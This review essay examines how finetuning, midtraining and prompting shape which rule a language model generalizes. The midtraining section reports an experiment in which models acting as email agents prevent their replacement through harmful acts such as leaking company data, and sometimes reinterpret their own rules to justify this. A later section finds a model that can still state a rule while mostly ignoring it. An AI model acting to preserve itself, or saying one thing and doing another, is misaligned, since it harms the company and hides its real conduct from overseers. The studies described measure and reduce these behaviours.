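Finetuned models can appear to transfer well to new tasks even when the finetuning data taught them very little. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on narrow datasets, such as poems with their titles, and then gave it general requests. The model finetuned on poems wrote poems when asked, but it answered a question about the names of American states in plain prose. An automated judge compared each model's answers with those of a Llama 2 7B finetuned on 1,030 varied instructions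 and responses. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

| Change to Llama 2 7B | Training examples | Wins against the instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Varied responses without their instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% |
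| Three hand-written rules | 0 | 24.4% |

Finetuning on 571 poems can't teach a model how American states got their names, so it must have learned this in pretraining. The ability to match a response to an instruction also seems to come from pretraining. Before finetuning, Llama 2 gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to another instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction training. But before finetuning, it gave other kinds of text an even higher probability.

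The three rules show that a small change can be enough. They make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, discourage repeated words, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular words. They worked as well as the best narrow dataset, even though they contain no information about poems, states or instructions. Chess was the exception among the datasets. The chess model answered almost everything with a chess game, which Hewitt and colleagues attribute partly to nearly all games beginning with the same few moves.

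Hewitt and colleagues' results make it more plausible that a small dataset can uncover a broad skill, but they don't make the ambiguity in AmbiBench irrelevant. In their experiments, four quite different datasets brought out instruction following, whereas AmbiBench's control prompts didn't help davinci.

Researchers can estimate how much of an improvement draws on what a model already had by changing its internal activity without training it. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) applied this method to the tendency to follow the text in a prompt instead of remembered facts. Training raised the rate from 46.7% to 75.9%. Pushing the untrained model's activity along a direction it already contained raised the rate to 58.4%, an increase equal to 40% of the gain from training. The other 60% wasn't necessarily new, since one fixed push is a crude substitute for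 training.

Finetuning on enough data can also teach a model a great deal. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) trained models from scratch on the large datasets that developers normally use after pretraining. These models did surprisingly well on competitive benchmarks, although pretrained models always did better. But 272 short prompts don't contain enough English to teach a model the language from scratch. With a smaller dataset, more of any broad improvement must come from what the model had already learned.

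### Which conditions predict transfer

The amount of training data is a poor guide.

| Study | Tasks used in training | Training prompts | New tasks with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 4 | 272 | Unfamiliar features in similar sentences |
| Min and colleagues | 61 | 240,000 | New datasets and new subjects |
| Wei and colleagues | 22 | At least 128,000 (smaller models) | Operations on number lists |
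| Sorensen and colleagues | Most of a collection of over 90 | 38,800 | The number game, for two of three models |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 8 | 20,000, five times each | Negation |

Some of these totals are larger than necessary. Most of the effect of symbol tuning appeared in the first quarter to half of the training. Replacing five-sixths of the data with ordinary instructions only slightly reduced performance on new classification tasks, but it weakened the effect on swapped labels.

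The variety of training datasets matters more than their number. Min and colleagues compared two sets of 13 datasets, one mixing question answering, sentiment, hate speech and other tasks, and one limited to sentiment, topics and hate speech. The ordinary version of their model scored 45.6 after training on the mixed set and 38.8 after the narrow one, compared with 38.2 with no training. The mixed set also did better than all 61 datasets, which gave 43.3, though scores varied a lot with the datasets chosen. In the symbol-tuning study, training on only one or two datasets helped with arbitrary labels but hurt where labels had their usual meaning. Four training tasks were enough in AmbiBench because the new tasks were so similar to them.

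A shared format helps, especially when the model has to produce the label directly. It isn't necessary, since models improved on the number lists without it, but those models had at least ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large and had already been trained extensively on instructions.

The improvement doesn't require a large model, and it doesn't grow steadily with size. Finetuning on solved examples improved models with a few hundred million parameters, and in symbol tuning the largest model often gained least, probably because it already used examples well. Larger models do seem less likely to lose accuracy on ordinary prompts, since the 8-billion-parameter model did and the larger ones didn't.

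The results on swapped labels and altered arithmetic suggest that the improvement also depends on whether the new task agrees with what the model already knows. Finetuning on a few hundred ambiguous prompts about complaints and languages might well help a model sort the shop's mail by urgency, a distinction it already understands. It would probably help much less if the owner wanted urgent mail labeled "can wait".

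## How readily a model's preference between two rules can be changed

Swapped labels and altered arithmetic were hard for models because the examples had to overcome a strong preference for the ordinary meaning. Models also have preferences between rules that are equally ordinary, and researchers have found ways to measure and change these preferences.

### Measuring a preference between two rules

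The usual method needs two rules that agree on all the training data and disagree on all the test items. The model learns from the training data, either through finetuning or from a prompt, and the researchers count how often its test answers follow each rule:

preference for rule 1 = test answers that follow rule 1 / all test answers

With only two possible labels, every answer matches one rule or the other, even if the model is guessing. A model that always follows rule 1 scores 100%, and one that always follows rule 2 scores 0%. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may be mixing the rules or may have learned neither. A good experiment therefore also tests whether the model can learn each rule separately.

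Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a test of this kind called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set. It pairs each of four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". This gives 20 tasks. In simplified form, one of them looks like this:

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Role |
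|---|---|---|---|
| The sailor is humming. | Yes | Yes | Training, label 1 |
| A sailor hummed. | No | No | Training, label 0 |
| A sailor is humming. | Yes | No | Test |
| The sailor hummed. | No | Yes | Test |

The real sentences are longer and often contain a distracting second verb. The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, and tasks about particular words, such as irregular verbs, test the model on new words. A model therefore can't do well by memorizing templates or vocabulary.

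Each model gets a score from −1, if it always follows the surface feature, to 1, if it always follows grammar. If a model makes equally many errors on both labels, its score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of its answers that follow grammar, so a model that follows grammar in 75% of its answers scores 0.5.

The experiments used 13 versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in missing words. Twelve were pretrained for the study, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words. There were 3,471 finetuning runs in total.

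In the control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, most models scored almost perfectly, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features. The researchers excluded any run in which the model had failed the relevant control. When both features predicted the label, only the public version preferred the grammatical feature with any consistency, and it still often followed the surface feature. The other models clearly preferred surface features. Models could therefore recognize a grammatical feature well before they would rely on it over a surface one.

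The preference also depended on the pair of features. Most models chose grammar over sentence length, but they strongly preferred whether every word began with a capital letter over grammar. The public version usually chose grammar over the presence of "the", even though "the" predicted every training label.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used the same method with prompts. They tested davinci and text-davinci-002, the two models compared in AmbiBench's finetuning experiment. Each prompt had 16 labelled texts, eight per label, that did not show which feature determined the label. For example, positive film reviews might be labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, and the models would then be tested on positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. They used 1,200 test items and averaged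 the results over three sets of examples.

Both models strongly preferred to label reviews by sentiment rather than by length, punctuation or source. For online comments, neither had a clear preference for labeling by toxicity or by features such as which religion the comment mentioned. The models differed on tasks with two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Davinci tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether the same words appeared in both texts, while text-davinci-002 relied more on meaning. The researchers suggest this may be because text-davinci-002's instruction training included similar tasks, though the two models also had different pretraining data.

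### Adding examples that settle the matter

The most direct way to change which rule a model follows is to include training examples where the rules disagree. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training sentences with sentences whose labels followed grammar and contradicted the surface feature. Each task had about 10,000 training sentences, so they replaced about 10, 30 or 100.

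| Words of pretraining | Share of settling examples at which grammar took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly at 0% |

These patterns describe the 20 tasks taken together, and individual tasks could differ. When irregular past-tense verbs competed with capitalization, the public model, pretrained on 30 billion words, reliably chose grammar after 10 sentences that settled which rule applied. Models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 such sentences, and those pretrained on 1 million words never chose grammar reliably. The effect of increasing pretraining from 1 billion to 30 billion words is less certain, because the evidence comes from that one public model, which was also trained on additional kinds of text.

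Even 10 sentences whose labels fit only the grammatical rule would be overwhelming evidence for an ideal Bayesian learner. If the learner allowed for a 1% chance of a wrong label, each of these sentences would multiply the odds in favour of that rule by 99, and all ten would multiply them by about 10^20. A network can still keep the surface rule for the other 9,990 sentences and either memorize the ten exceptions or get them wrong with little effect on its average loss.

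In the Bayesian formula, the odds before the data represent the model's bias. Settling examples, which fit only one of the two rules, change only the odds after the data. The fall in the number of settling examples needed to switch a model to grammar is therefore better evidence of a change in bias than the switch itself. The number needed also shows differences that a purely ambiguous test misses. Two models may both follow the surface feature every time, yet one may switch after 30 settling examples and the other only after 100.

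Si and colleagues tried something similar with prompts, but replaced half of the 16 examples. They also tested label words that hinted at the intended feature, an instruction that named the feature, and a short explanation after each example. The table gives the average share of answers that followed the intended feature. The "usual" feature is the one the dataset was made for, such as toxicity, and the "other" is a competing feature, such as length.

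| Prompt | Davinci, usual | Text-davinci-002, usual | Davinci, other | Text-davinci-002, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples settle it | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

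The columns for the usual feature leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred almost every time, so a model's two starting scores don't add up to 100%.

Eight examples that ruled out text-davinci-002's preferred feature raised its use of the other feature only to about half the time. RoBERTa's preference changed when such examples made up 1% or less of its training data, but 1% was 100 sentences, so by number of examples the two results are not as far apart as they first appear. Some of the low scores may also reflect a lack of ability. A model that can't judge from a few examples whether two texts share the same words will score about 50% on that feature, whatever its preference.

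The model's default preference could reverse when it clearly recognized a feature. In one task, two rules fit the examples. The label could depend on whether one sentence followed from another, or on whether the text came from a government document or a work of fiction. Text-davinci-002 classified text by source 28.7% of the time when the labels were 0 and 1, and 95.5% of the time when the labels named the source. Label words had almost no effect when the competing feature was text length or shared words.

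### Meta-learning the starting weights

Researchers can also try to give a network a chosen bias before it sees the task. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, using formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a precise rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They wanted the network to prefer simple rules, which combine only a few basic operations such as "repeat" and "either/or".

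They first wrote a program that generates random languages, with simple ones more likely, and then used it to meta-train a network in repeated episodes. In each episode:

1. The program picks a language and produces some training strings and some test strings.
2. A copy of the network trains on the training strings in the ordinary way.
3. The copy tries to predict the test strings.
4. The algorithm adjusts the original network's weights so that a future copy would do better after the same training.

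If w stands for the original network's weights and w′ for the copy's weights after training, the adjustment is:

new w = w − step size × gradient of the test loss at w′, taken with respect to w

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change in the starting weights would raise the test loss most, so the algorithm moves the weights in the opposite direction. The resulting network is a good starting point for learning many languages but isn't yet fitted to any particular one.

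The researchers tested the network on 56 languages it had not seen. It learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task, whereas an otherwise identical network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian program. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days.

They then trained the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. The new starting weights made little difference with this much data. The network's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next words it is choosing among) was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary network. The difference was larger for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the data, where perplexity was 51.2 compared with 57.4. The network also got better at sentences with several nested phrases, such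 as "the book on the chair in the room", which resemble the repetition in the formal languages. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the study, disputes that the English results show rapid learning, and the small gain on the full corpus partly supports that objection.

#### Whether the network acquired a prior

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths gave their network favourable starting weights rather than a Bayesian prior. A prior keeps affecting a Bayesian learner's conclusions throughout learning, but the network's later training only minimizes its prediction errors, and nothing in that training favours simple rules.

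Well and colleagues tested this by training the network for longer. The original experiment used only 6 passes over the data when there were 10 training strings, and 15 passes when there were 100. When they extended training to 55 passes, the network's errors on new strings gradually increased, most clearly for languages in which few test strings also appeared in training.

They also looked at the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, which requires counting. The network got a perfect score on the original study's measure after 1,000 examples, but that measure considers only the 25 most common strings, many of which appear in training. The longest training string had 16 A's. The network correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 A's but failed on all longer ones, whereas the Bayesian program had found the exact rule. The network generalized substantially beyond its training data,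 but a learner with the rule "equally many of each" would have handled the longer strings too.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether meta-training gives a network a preference for simplicity. They meta-trained networks on a collection of 5,000 formal languages, some on mostly simple languages and others on mostly complex ones. Both groups then learned new languages much better than ordinary networks, and about equally well. If meta-training had copied a preference for simplicity from the data, the networks trained on complex languages should have done worse.

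Meta-training on a single language could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000. One such language consists of ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on, with the letters changed from episode to episode. Languages that don't require counting or a similar kind of memory helped little under the same procedure. Meta-training also didn't help a type of network that can't learn to count exactly. The researchers conclude that meta-training builds useful mechanisms, such as a counter, into the weights. They didn't look for a counter inside the networks, so this is an inference from what the networks learned.

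These objections undermine the claim that the network acquired the Bayesian program's prior. They don't show that its inductive bias stayed the same, since favourable starting weights and brief training also affect how a network generalizes. Finetuning a language model is similar, since it usually starts from very informative weights and makes relatively few changes to them. But choosing the mix of training episodes doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt that mix as its prior. Davinci could have learned from AmbiBench's episodes how to compare labelled sentences without learning that the two features in a pair are equally likely to matter.

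The results may not carry over directly to modern language models, which are Transformers. McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well on Transformers than on the older type of network they used.

### Changing what the model has read

Developers can also change a preference by training the model, before finetuning, on documents that describe the preference they want. Some AI companies write a "model spec", which sets out how their models should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on many synthetic documents discussing such a spec, then finetuned them on examples of the desired behaviour.

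The researchers' simplest experiment used finetuning conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A model could have these preferences because it favours affordable things, because it favours American things, or merely because it has particular tastes in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each spec, then finetuned both copies on identical cheese conversations.

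The affordability model preferred cheaper items in areas the cheese data never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The other model gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Both models were finetuned on the same cheese conversations, so this difference must come from the midtraining.

To check whether the documents alone had created these preferences, the researchers gave other midtrained models general instruction training without any cheese conversations. On average over four repetitions with different random seeds, these models showed the intended values less often than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

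Cheese data that fit both values equally well could still strengthen one of them. The Bayesian formula shows how this could happen once it includes a third explanation, that the preferences are only about cheese. Suppose midtraining on the affordability documents leaves the three explanations with the probabilities in the first column below. Each cheese preference is certain under either general value, but has a probability of one half if tastes in cheese are arbitrary. After five preferences, the probability of each value relative to that of arbitrary taste has grown by a factor of 32.

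| Explanation | Probability after midtraining | Probability after five cheese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Favours affordable things | 30% | 90% |
| Favours American things | 1% | 3% |
| Has arbitrary tastes in cheese | 69% | 7% |

The odds between affordability and American values stay at 30 to 1 throughout. The cheese data only make it more likely that some general value explains the preferences, and midtraining has determined which one. Llama doesn't literally do this calculation, but the calculation fits the finding that the two kinds of training work better together.

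#### From cheese to harmful actions

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. The model can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking company data. The spec for this experiment explains why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The finetuning data were short conversations in which the assistant behaved as the spec describes, but they didn't involve email, tools or the discovery of hidden information.

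Midtraining and finetuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Finetuning alone, on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Midtraining alone was also much less effective than the combination.

The midtraining documents totaled 41 million tokens, and the researchers varied the finetuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Adding midtraining helped at every size. With it, Qwen2.5 matched the results of finetuning alone using about a fortieth of the finetuning data. Qwen3 did so with about a sixtieth, or a tenth when the data included reasoning. With the most data, finetuning Qwen3 on reasoning without midtraining did nearly as well as using both, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. A harder test would be needed to tell whether midtraining still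 helps at that scale.

The content of the documents also affected how often Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own rules to excuse a harmful action. It did so 20% of the time with a spec that listed five rules without explanations. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the original rules reduced it to 2%.

The cheese experiment gives clearer evidence about preferences between rules because it pairs two opposite specs with the same finetuning data. The email experiment has no model midtrained towards an opposite motive. Its documents also discuss self-preservation at length, so the models may have learned fairly directly how to act in such cases. A preference from midtraining can also be fragile. Baines and colleagues found that a small share of conflicting examples in later finetuning could override it.

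### Whether finetuning and prompting share one bias

The experiments measured RoBERTa's preferences by finetuning it, and those of davinci and text-davinci-002 by prompting them. If a model generalizes in the same way from both, a quick test with a prompt could predict what it would learn from finetuning on the same examples. The shop owner could then put sixteen German complaints and English thank-you notes in a prompt and test the model on an English complaint to predict whether finetuning on five hundred such emails would teach it to sort by language.

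In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, which pretraining is unlikely to have covered. They used 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each model learned from the same set of 1 to 1,024 strings, either by finetuning or from a prompt. The researchers then tested whether the model gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with one small error.

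Finetuning generally worked better than learning from prompts on the language the model had learned. With enough finetuning examples, every model became almost perfect, while the results of learning from prompts varied greatly between models and depended on which symbols the strings used. Finetuning lost this advantage on languages with slightly different grammars. There, the two methods did about equally well, and they did well only on the grammar closest to the original.

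The researchers compared the biases by checking whether the same strings were hard to predict after finetuning and after learning from a prompt. The correlation between the two sets of losses was positive but always below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the two ways of learning have similar biases at first and diverge as the model learns the language better.

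The falling correlation is only indirect evidence about a preference between two rules, because two models could have high losses on the same strings and still disagree on every case where the rules conflict. The correlation may also fall for another reason. Once a model has learned a language well, most valid strings may have similar losses, so small random differences affect the correlation more. The researchers acknowledge that they measured bias only through the losses on valid strings. Giving a model the same ambiguous examples in both ways and testing it on cases where the rules conflict would answer the question more directly.

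Other evidence shows that the two biases can differ greatly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts and tested what it could infer from them. One dataset described fictional celebrities. Some always had their names before their descriptions, while others appeared in both orders. When given descriptions of celebrities whose names had always come first, the finetuned model almost never picked the right name, preferring other names that had come after descriptions in training. When the whole dataset was in its prompt instead, the model was almost always right.

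The advantage of putting the data in the prompt over finetuning on it was smaller for invented comparisons, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. It almost disappeared for some harder inferences. When the researchers had a model draw inferences from the data in its prompt and added these to the finetuning set, the finetuned model often did as well as one with all the data in its prompt, or better.

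The two studies are compatible because recognizing a pattern in strings and drawing a conclusion from a fact are different tasks. But Lampinen and colleagues' results make it risky to predict how a model will generalize after finetuning from how it generalizes from examples in a prompt. A model that sorts the shop's mail by complaint after reading sixteen examples in its prompt may learn to sort it by language when finetuned on five hundred.

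### New defaults, better inference and existing preferences

When training changes how a model handles ambiguous examples, three explanations are easy to confuse. The model may have gained a new default or become better at using evidence, or the training may have brought out a preference or skill the model already had.

A simple model separates a new default from better use of evidence. Suppose a prompt contains k examples that favour rule 2 over rule 1. Then:

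odds of following rule 2 = D × W^k

D is the default expressed as odds, and W is how strongly the model responds to each settling example. The table shows how often a model that starts with odds of 3 to 1 for rule 1 and responds weakly (W = 2) would follow rule 2 before training and after two different changes.

| Model | No settling examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 40% | 57% | 73% |
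| New default (3 to 1 for rule 2) | 75% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Better use of evidence (W = 10) | 25% | 77% | 97% | Over 99% |

A test with two or three settling examples would show a large improvement whether the model's default has changed or the model has become better at using evidence. Only the column with no settling examples shows whether the default has changed. Testing the opposite rule would also help. When one example favours rule 1, the original model follows that rule 86% of the time, the model with the new default 40%, and the model that uses evidence better 97%.

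The improvement on AmbiBench seems to come mainly from better use of evidence. The two features in each pair were equally likely to determine the letter, so replacing a default for one with an equally strong default for the other would not raise average accuracy. A more balanced default could help a little. In the example above, with one settling sentence, it would raise average accuracy over the two rules from 63% to 67%, whereas raising W to 10 would raise it to 87%. Davinci may also have acquired a more general default, such as expecting a single feature of the sentence to determine the letter. Average accuracy doesn't separate this effect from a better response to each example.

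The cheese experiment shows a change in the default, since the two copies of Llama gave different answers after identical finetuning. Warstadt and colleagues' results also show one. Models with more pretraining needed less evidence to rely on grammar, and the control tasks show that models with less pretraining could recognize it too.

With either kind of change, training may bring out something the model already had rather than create something new. Llama presumably had a concept of affordability before midtraining, so it didn't have to learn what "cheap" means from the documents. The public RoBERTa model switched from the capitalization rule to the irregular-verb rule when only 10 of its 10,000 training sentences settled which rule was right, and 10 sentences are far too few to teach a model English verbs. Text-davinci-002 began to sort texts by source when the labels named the source,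 with no change in its weights. If a few words in the prompt can reproduce an effect, that effect is weak evidence that training built a new ability.

A single finetuning run can change both a model's default and its use of evidence. In the flight-booking experiment, training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses led Gemma to improve from round to round, which suggests it made better use of the user's choices. The training also discouraged any assumption that everyone wants cheap flights, because simulated users who preferred expensive flights were as common as those who preferred cheap ones. Most real people do want cheap flights, so losing that default may have made the trained models somewhat less accurate with them in the early rounds. This could be one reason the trained models beat the untrained ones only in some model families.

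## How long the shift lasts under further training

Developers often keep training a model after finetuning it, to add tasks, correct mistakes or make it safer, and this could undo what the model learned earlier. A search of preprints found no study that finetunes a model on ambiguous episodes, trains it on something else and then tests it again on unfamiliar ambiguous prompts. Tamkin and colleagues did no other training between finetuning davinci and testing it.

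Most of the evidence on persistence concerns motives and values. These studies track a model's default (D in the previous section), not its skill at using evidence (W). Either could fade while the other lasts. Fewer studies cover W.

### What later finetuning does to learning from examples

Suppose the shop owner has a model that learns well from example emails in its prompt, then finetunes it to sort emails by complaint without those examples. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses this kind of training mathematically in a simplified network.

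Each task in the analysis is a list of d hidden numbers, θ. The network receives an input x and must predict y = θ·x plus random noise. After pretraining on many tasks, it can work out θ from enough examples in the prompt, but without examples it can only predict zero. Finetuning then teaches it one task, θ0, from prompts without examples.

The table shows the remaining error for d = 5, excluding noise, as a share of the error from always answering zero. The columns with examples assume a very long prompt. The opposite task reverses the sign of every number in θ0.

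| Training | New task, no examples | New task, many examples | Opposite task, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Finetuning all weights | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Finetuning the value weights only | 22% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Value weights only, on prompts with and without examples | 22% | 0% | 4.9% |

After finetuning of all its weights, the network solves the new task perfectly without examples, but examples in the prompt now make it worse, even on that task. Finetuning only the value weights (the third row) preserves most of the network's ability to learn from examples. The query and key weights determine which parts of a prompt influence one another, and the value weights determine what information passes between them, so this method leaves the weights used to compare examples unchanged. Adding prompts with examples helps on the new task but quadruples the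 error on the opposite one.

Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they finetuned Qwen2.5 3B on humanities exam questions with no examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose on prompts without examples but fell on prompts with seven. Finetuning only the value weights avoided the fall. Adding prompts with examples helped on humanities questions but hurt on science questions. Exam questions are usually clear without examples, so this result is weak evidence about ambiguity. The model may just have adapted to short prompts.

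Small networks can stop learning from examples in their prompts even when training still rewards it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), every prompt contained an example that showed the answer. The networks first learned to use it, then slowly switched to labels stored in their weights, while their loss kept falling. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduced the switch, which took place between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. That is a lot of training, and the data included fixed pairings to memorize. AmbiBench's episodes have no such pairings because it randomizes its letters, but a later dataset in which complaints always go in folder A would have them.

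Memorizing a few facts can have a similar effect on a full language model. After Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) finetuned Gemini Nano 1 on such facts in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, the model sometimes gave the memorized answer when the prompt supplied a different one.

Finetuned skills in general can fade quickly. *Forget About It* (2025) finetuned models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on one task after another. After 2,000 steps on other tasks, the loss on the first was of the same order as for a model that had never trained on it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites Kotha and colleagues (2024), who found that finetuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt rather than erasing its abilities. That skew could still weaken the shift, because ambiguous episodes improve the model's ability to infer the right task.

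### Two motives for assigning a crew

Baines and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a preference. Their models play a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world, and two motives can guide the choice. A clerk with the Coin motive picks the cheapest crew, which maximizes profit because each voyage pays a fixed amount. A clerk with the Charter motive follows a rulebook in which price plays no part. A crew qualifies under the Charter if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage needs. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties.

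One of the training examples is a five-day voyage with a difficulty of 4, for which the crews quote these total prices:

| Crew | Skill | Total price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is both the cheapest crew and the only one with enough skill, so either motive leads to the same choice. If Kest charged 360 coins more, or 765 in total, a Coin clerk would choose Uvara, while a Charter clerk would still choose Kest. In the test cases, the two motives lead to different choices in this way, and the crew a Charter clerk would choose costs on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest.

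The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, and had three stages:

1. Midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one of the two motives, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. A control model read only ordinary text.
2. General instruction training on about 100 million tokens.
3. Finetuning on 8,192 demonstrations of a clerk assigning crews.

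The basic version uses an ambiguous demonstration set, in which all 8,192 demonstrations fit both motives. In two other versions, the researchers replaced 164 of these (2%) with demonstrations in which the motives conflict and the clerk follows one. The table shows how often each model made the Charter choice and the Coin choice in the test. In the remaining cases, the model named another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

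| Midtraining | All ambiguous | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% Charter, 7% Coin | 13% Charter, 82% Coin | 92% Charter, 5% Coin |
| Ordinary text only | 37% Charter, 55% Coin | 5% Charter, 92% Coin | 77% Charter, 9% Coin |
| Coin documents | 5% Charter, 92% Coin | 0% Charter, 62% Coin | 38% Charter, 46% Coin |

When the demonstrations were consistent with either motive, the documents determined which one the model adopted. But 164 demonstrations that conflicted with the documents cut the Charter model's Charter choices from 90% to 13% and the Coin model's Coin choices from 92% to 46%. The researchers describe both results as reversals, although the Coin model still chose Coin slightly more often than Charter.

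The documents' remaining influence can be measured as the gap between each model and the control model. For the Charter model, this gap was 53 percentage points with ambiguous demonstrations and only 8 after the conflicting ones. For the Coin model, it was 37 points both times, so the conflicting demonstrations moved that model about as far as they moved the control. This was the only case of strong resistance, and it rests on a single training run. In Gemma 3 27B, the gap for the Coin documents was just 6 points after the conflicting demonstrations.

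The number of demonstrations, 164, is a more reliable measure of the conflicting data than the number of tokens. The paper gives three token counts: 45,000 in the caption of its first figure, 80,000 in its introduction and 180,000 in an appendix on model size. Each demonstration has 300 to 1,200 tokens, so the total should be between 49,000 and 197,000. The count of 45,000 is therefore slightly too low, and either of the others is possible. The model also learned only from the clerk's answers, which make up about 2% of the text, or a few thousand tokens at most.

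#### Why so few demonstrations were enough

The other 8,028 demonstrations fit the Coin motive just as well as the Charter motive, so they gave the model no reason to keep the Charter motive. Once 164 demonstrations contradict the Charter and none contradict Coin, Coin is the only one of the two that fits the whole dataset, and a good learner should switch to it. RoBERTa did much the same when 1% of its training sentences showed which rule was right. The result is still bad news for a developer whose finetuning data contain a few mistakes that all favor the same wrong motive.

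Another mixture, in which 10% of the demonstrations favoured Charter, 10% favoured Coin and the rest were ambiguous, removed most of the effect of midtraining. This is harder to explain as good learning, because balanced evidence wouldn't change a Bayesian learner's odds between the two motives. The model may have concluded that clerks follow neither motive consistently, which would be reasonable, or the finetuning may have weakened the preference in some other way.

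Training on more documents helped only a little. With a billion tokens about the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air made the Charter choice 89% of the time after ambiguous demonstrations, but 17% of the time after the 2% of demonstrations that favoured Coin. Gemma 3 12B and 27B also lost their Charter preference. Midtraining had no clear effect on Gemma 3 4B.

The conflicting demonstrations also made the Charter model sensitive to price. When trained only on ambiguous demonstrations, it kept choosing the Charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. When 2% of the demonstrations favoured Coin, it chose the Charter's crew far less often as the extra cost grew.

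### What the models said and what they chose

The model that now mostly chose the cheapest crew was almost indistinguishable in conversation from the one that followed the Charter. Baines and colleagues gave both models a multiple-choice quiz on the Charter's rules, asked how they would pick a crew, and posed similar problems about ordinary workplaces, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses. They also asked whether a company should honour its fairness policy or buy from a cheaper supplier. The two models did equally well on the quiz, recited the rules about equally often, and endorsed following rules over profit at similar rates.

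A developer who only interviewed the model would therefore miss the change, because it could still name the rule but mostly didn't follow it. Davinci's successors had the opposite problem, since they could do a task without being able to name the rule. In a test on Gemma 3 27B, telling the model to follow the Charter by name brought no significant improvement, but putting the full rules in the prompt did.

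### Rules that no demonstration covers

Midtraining might also preserve rules that later finetuning never touches. Two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers, never affected the answer in the demonstrations. The researchers finetuned models only on demonstrations that followed the Charter, then tested them on cases that depended on those two rules.

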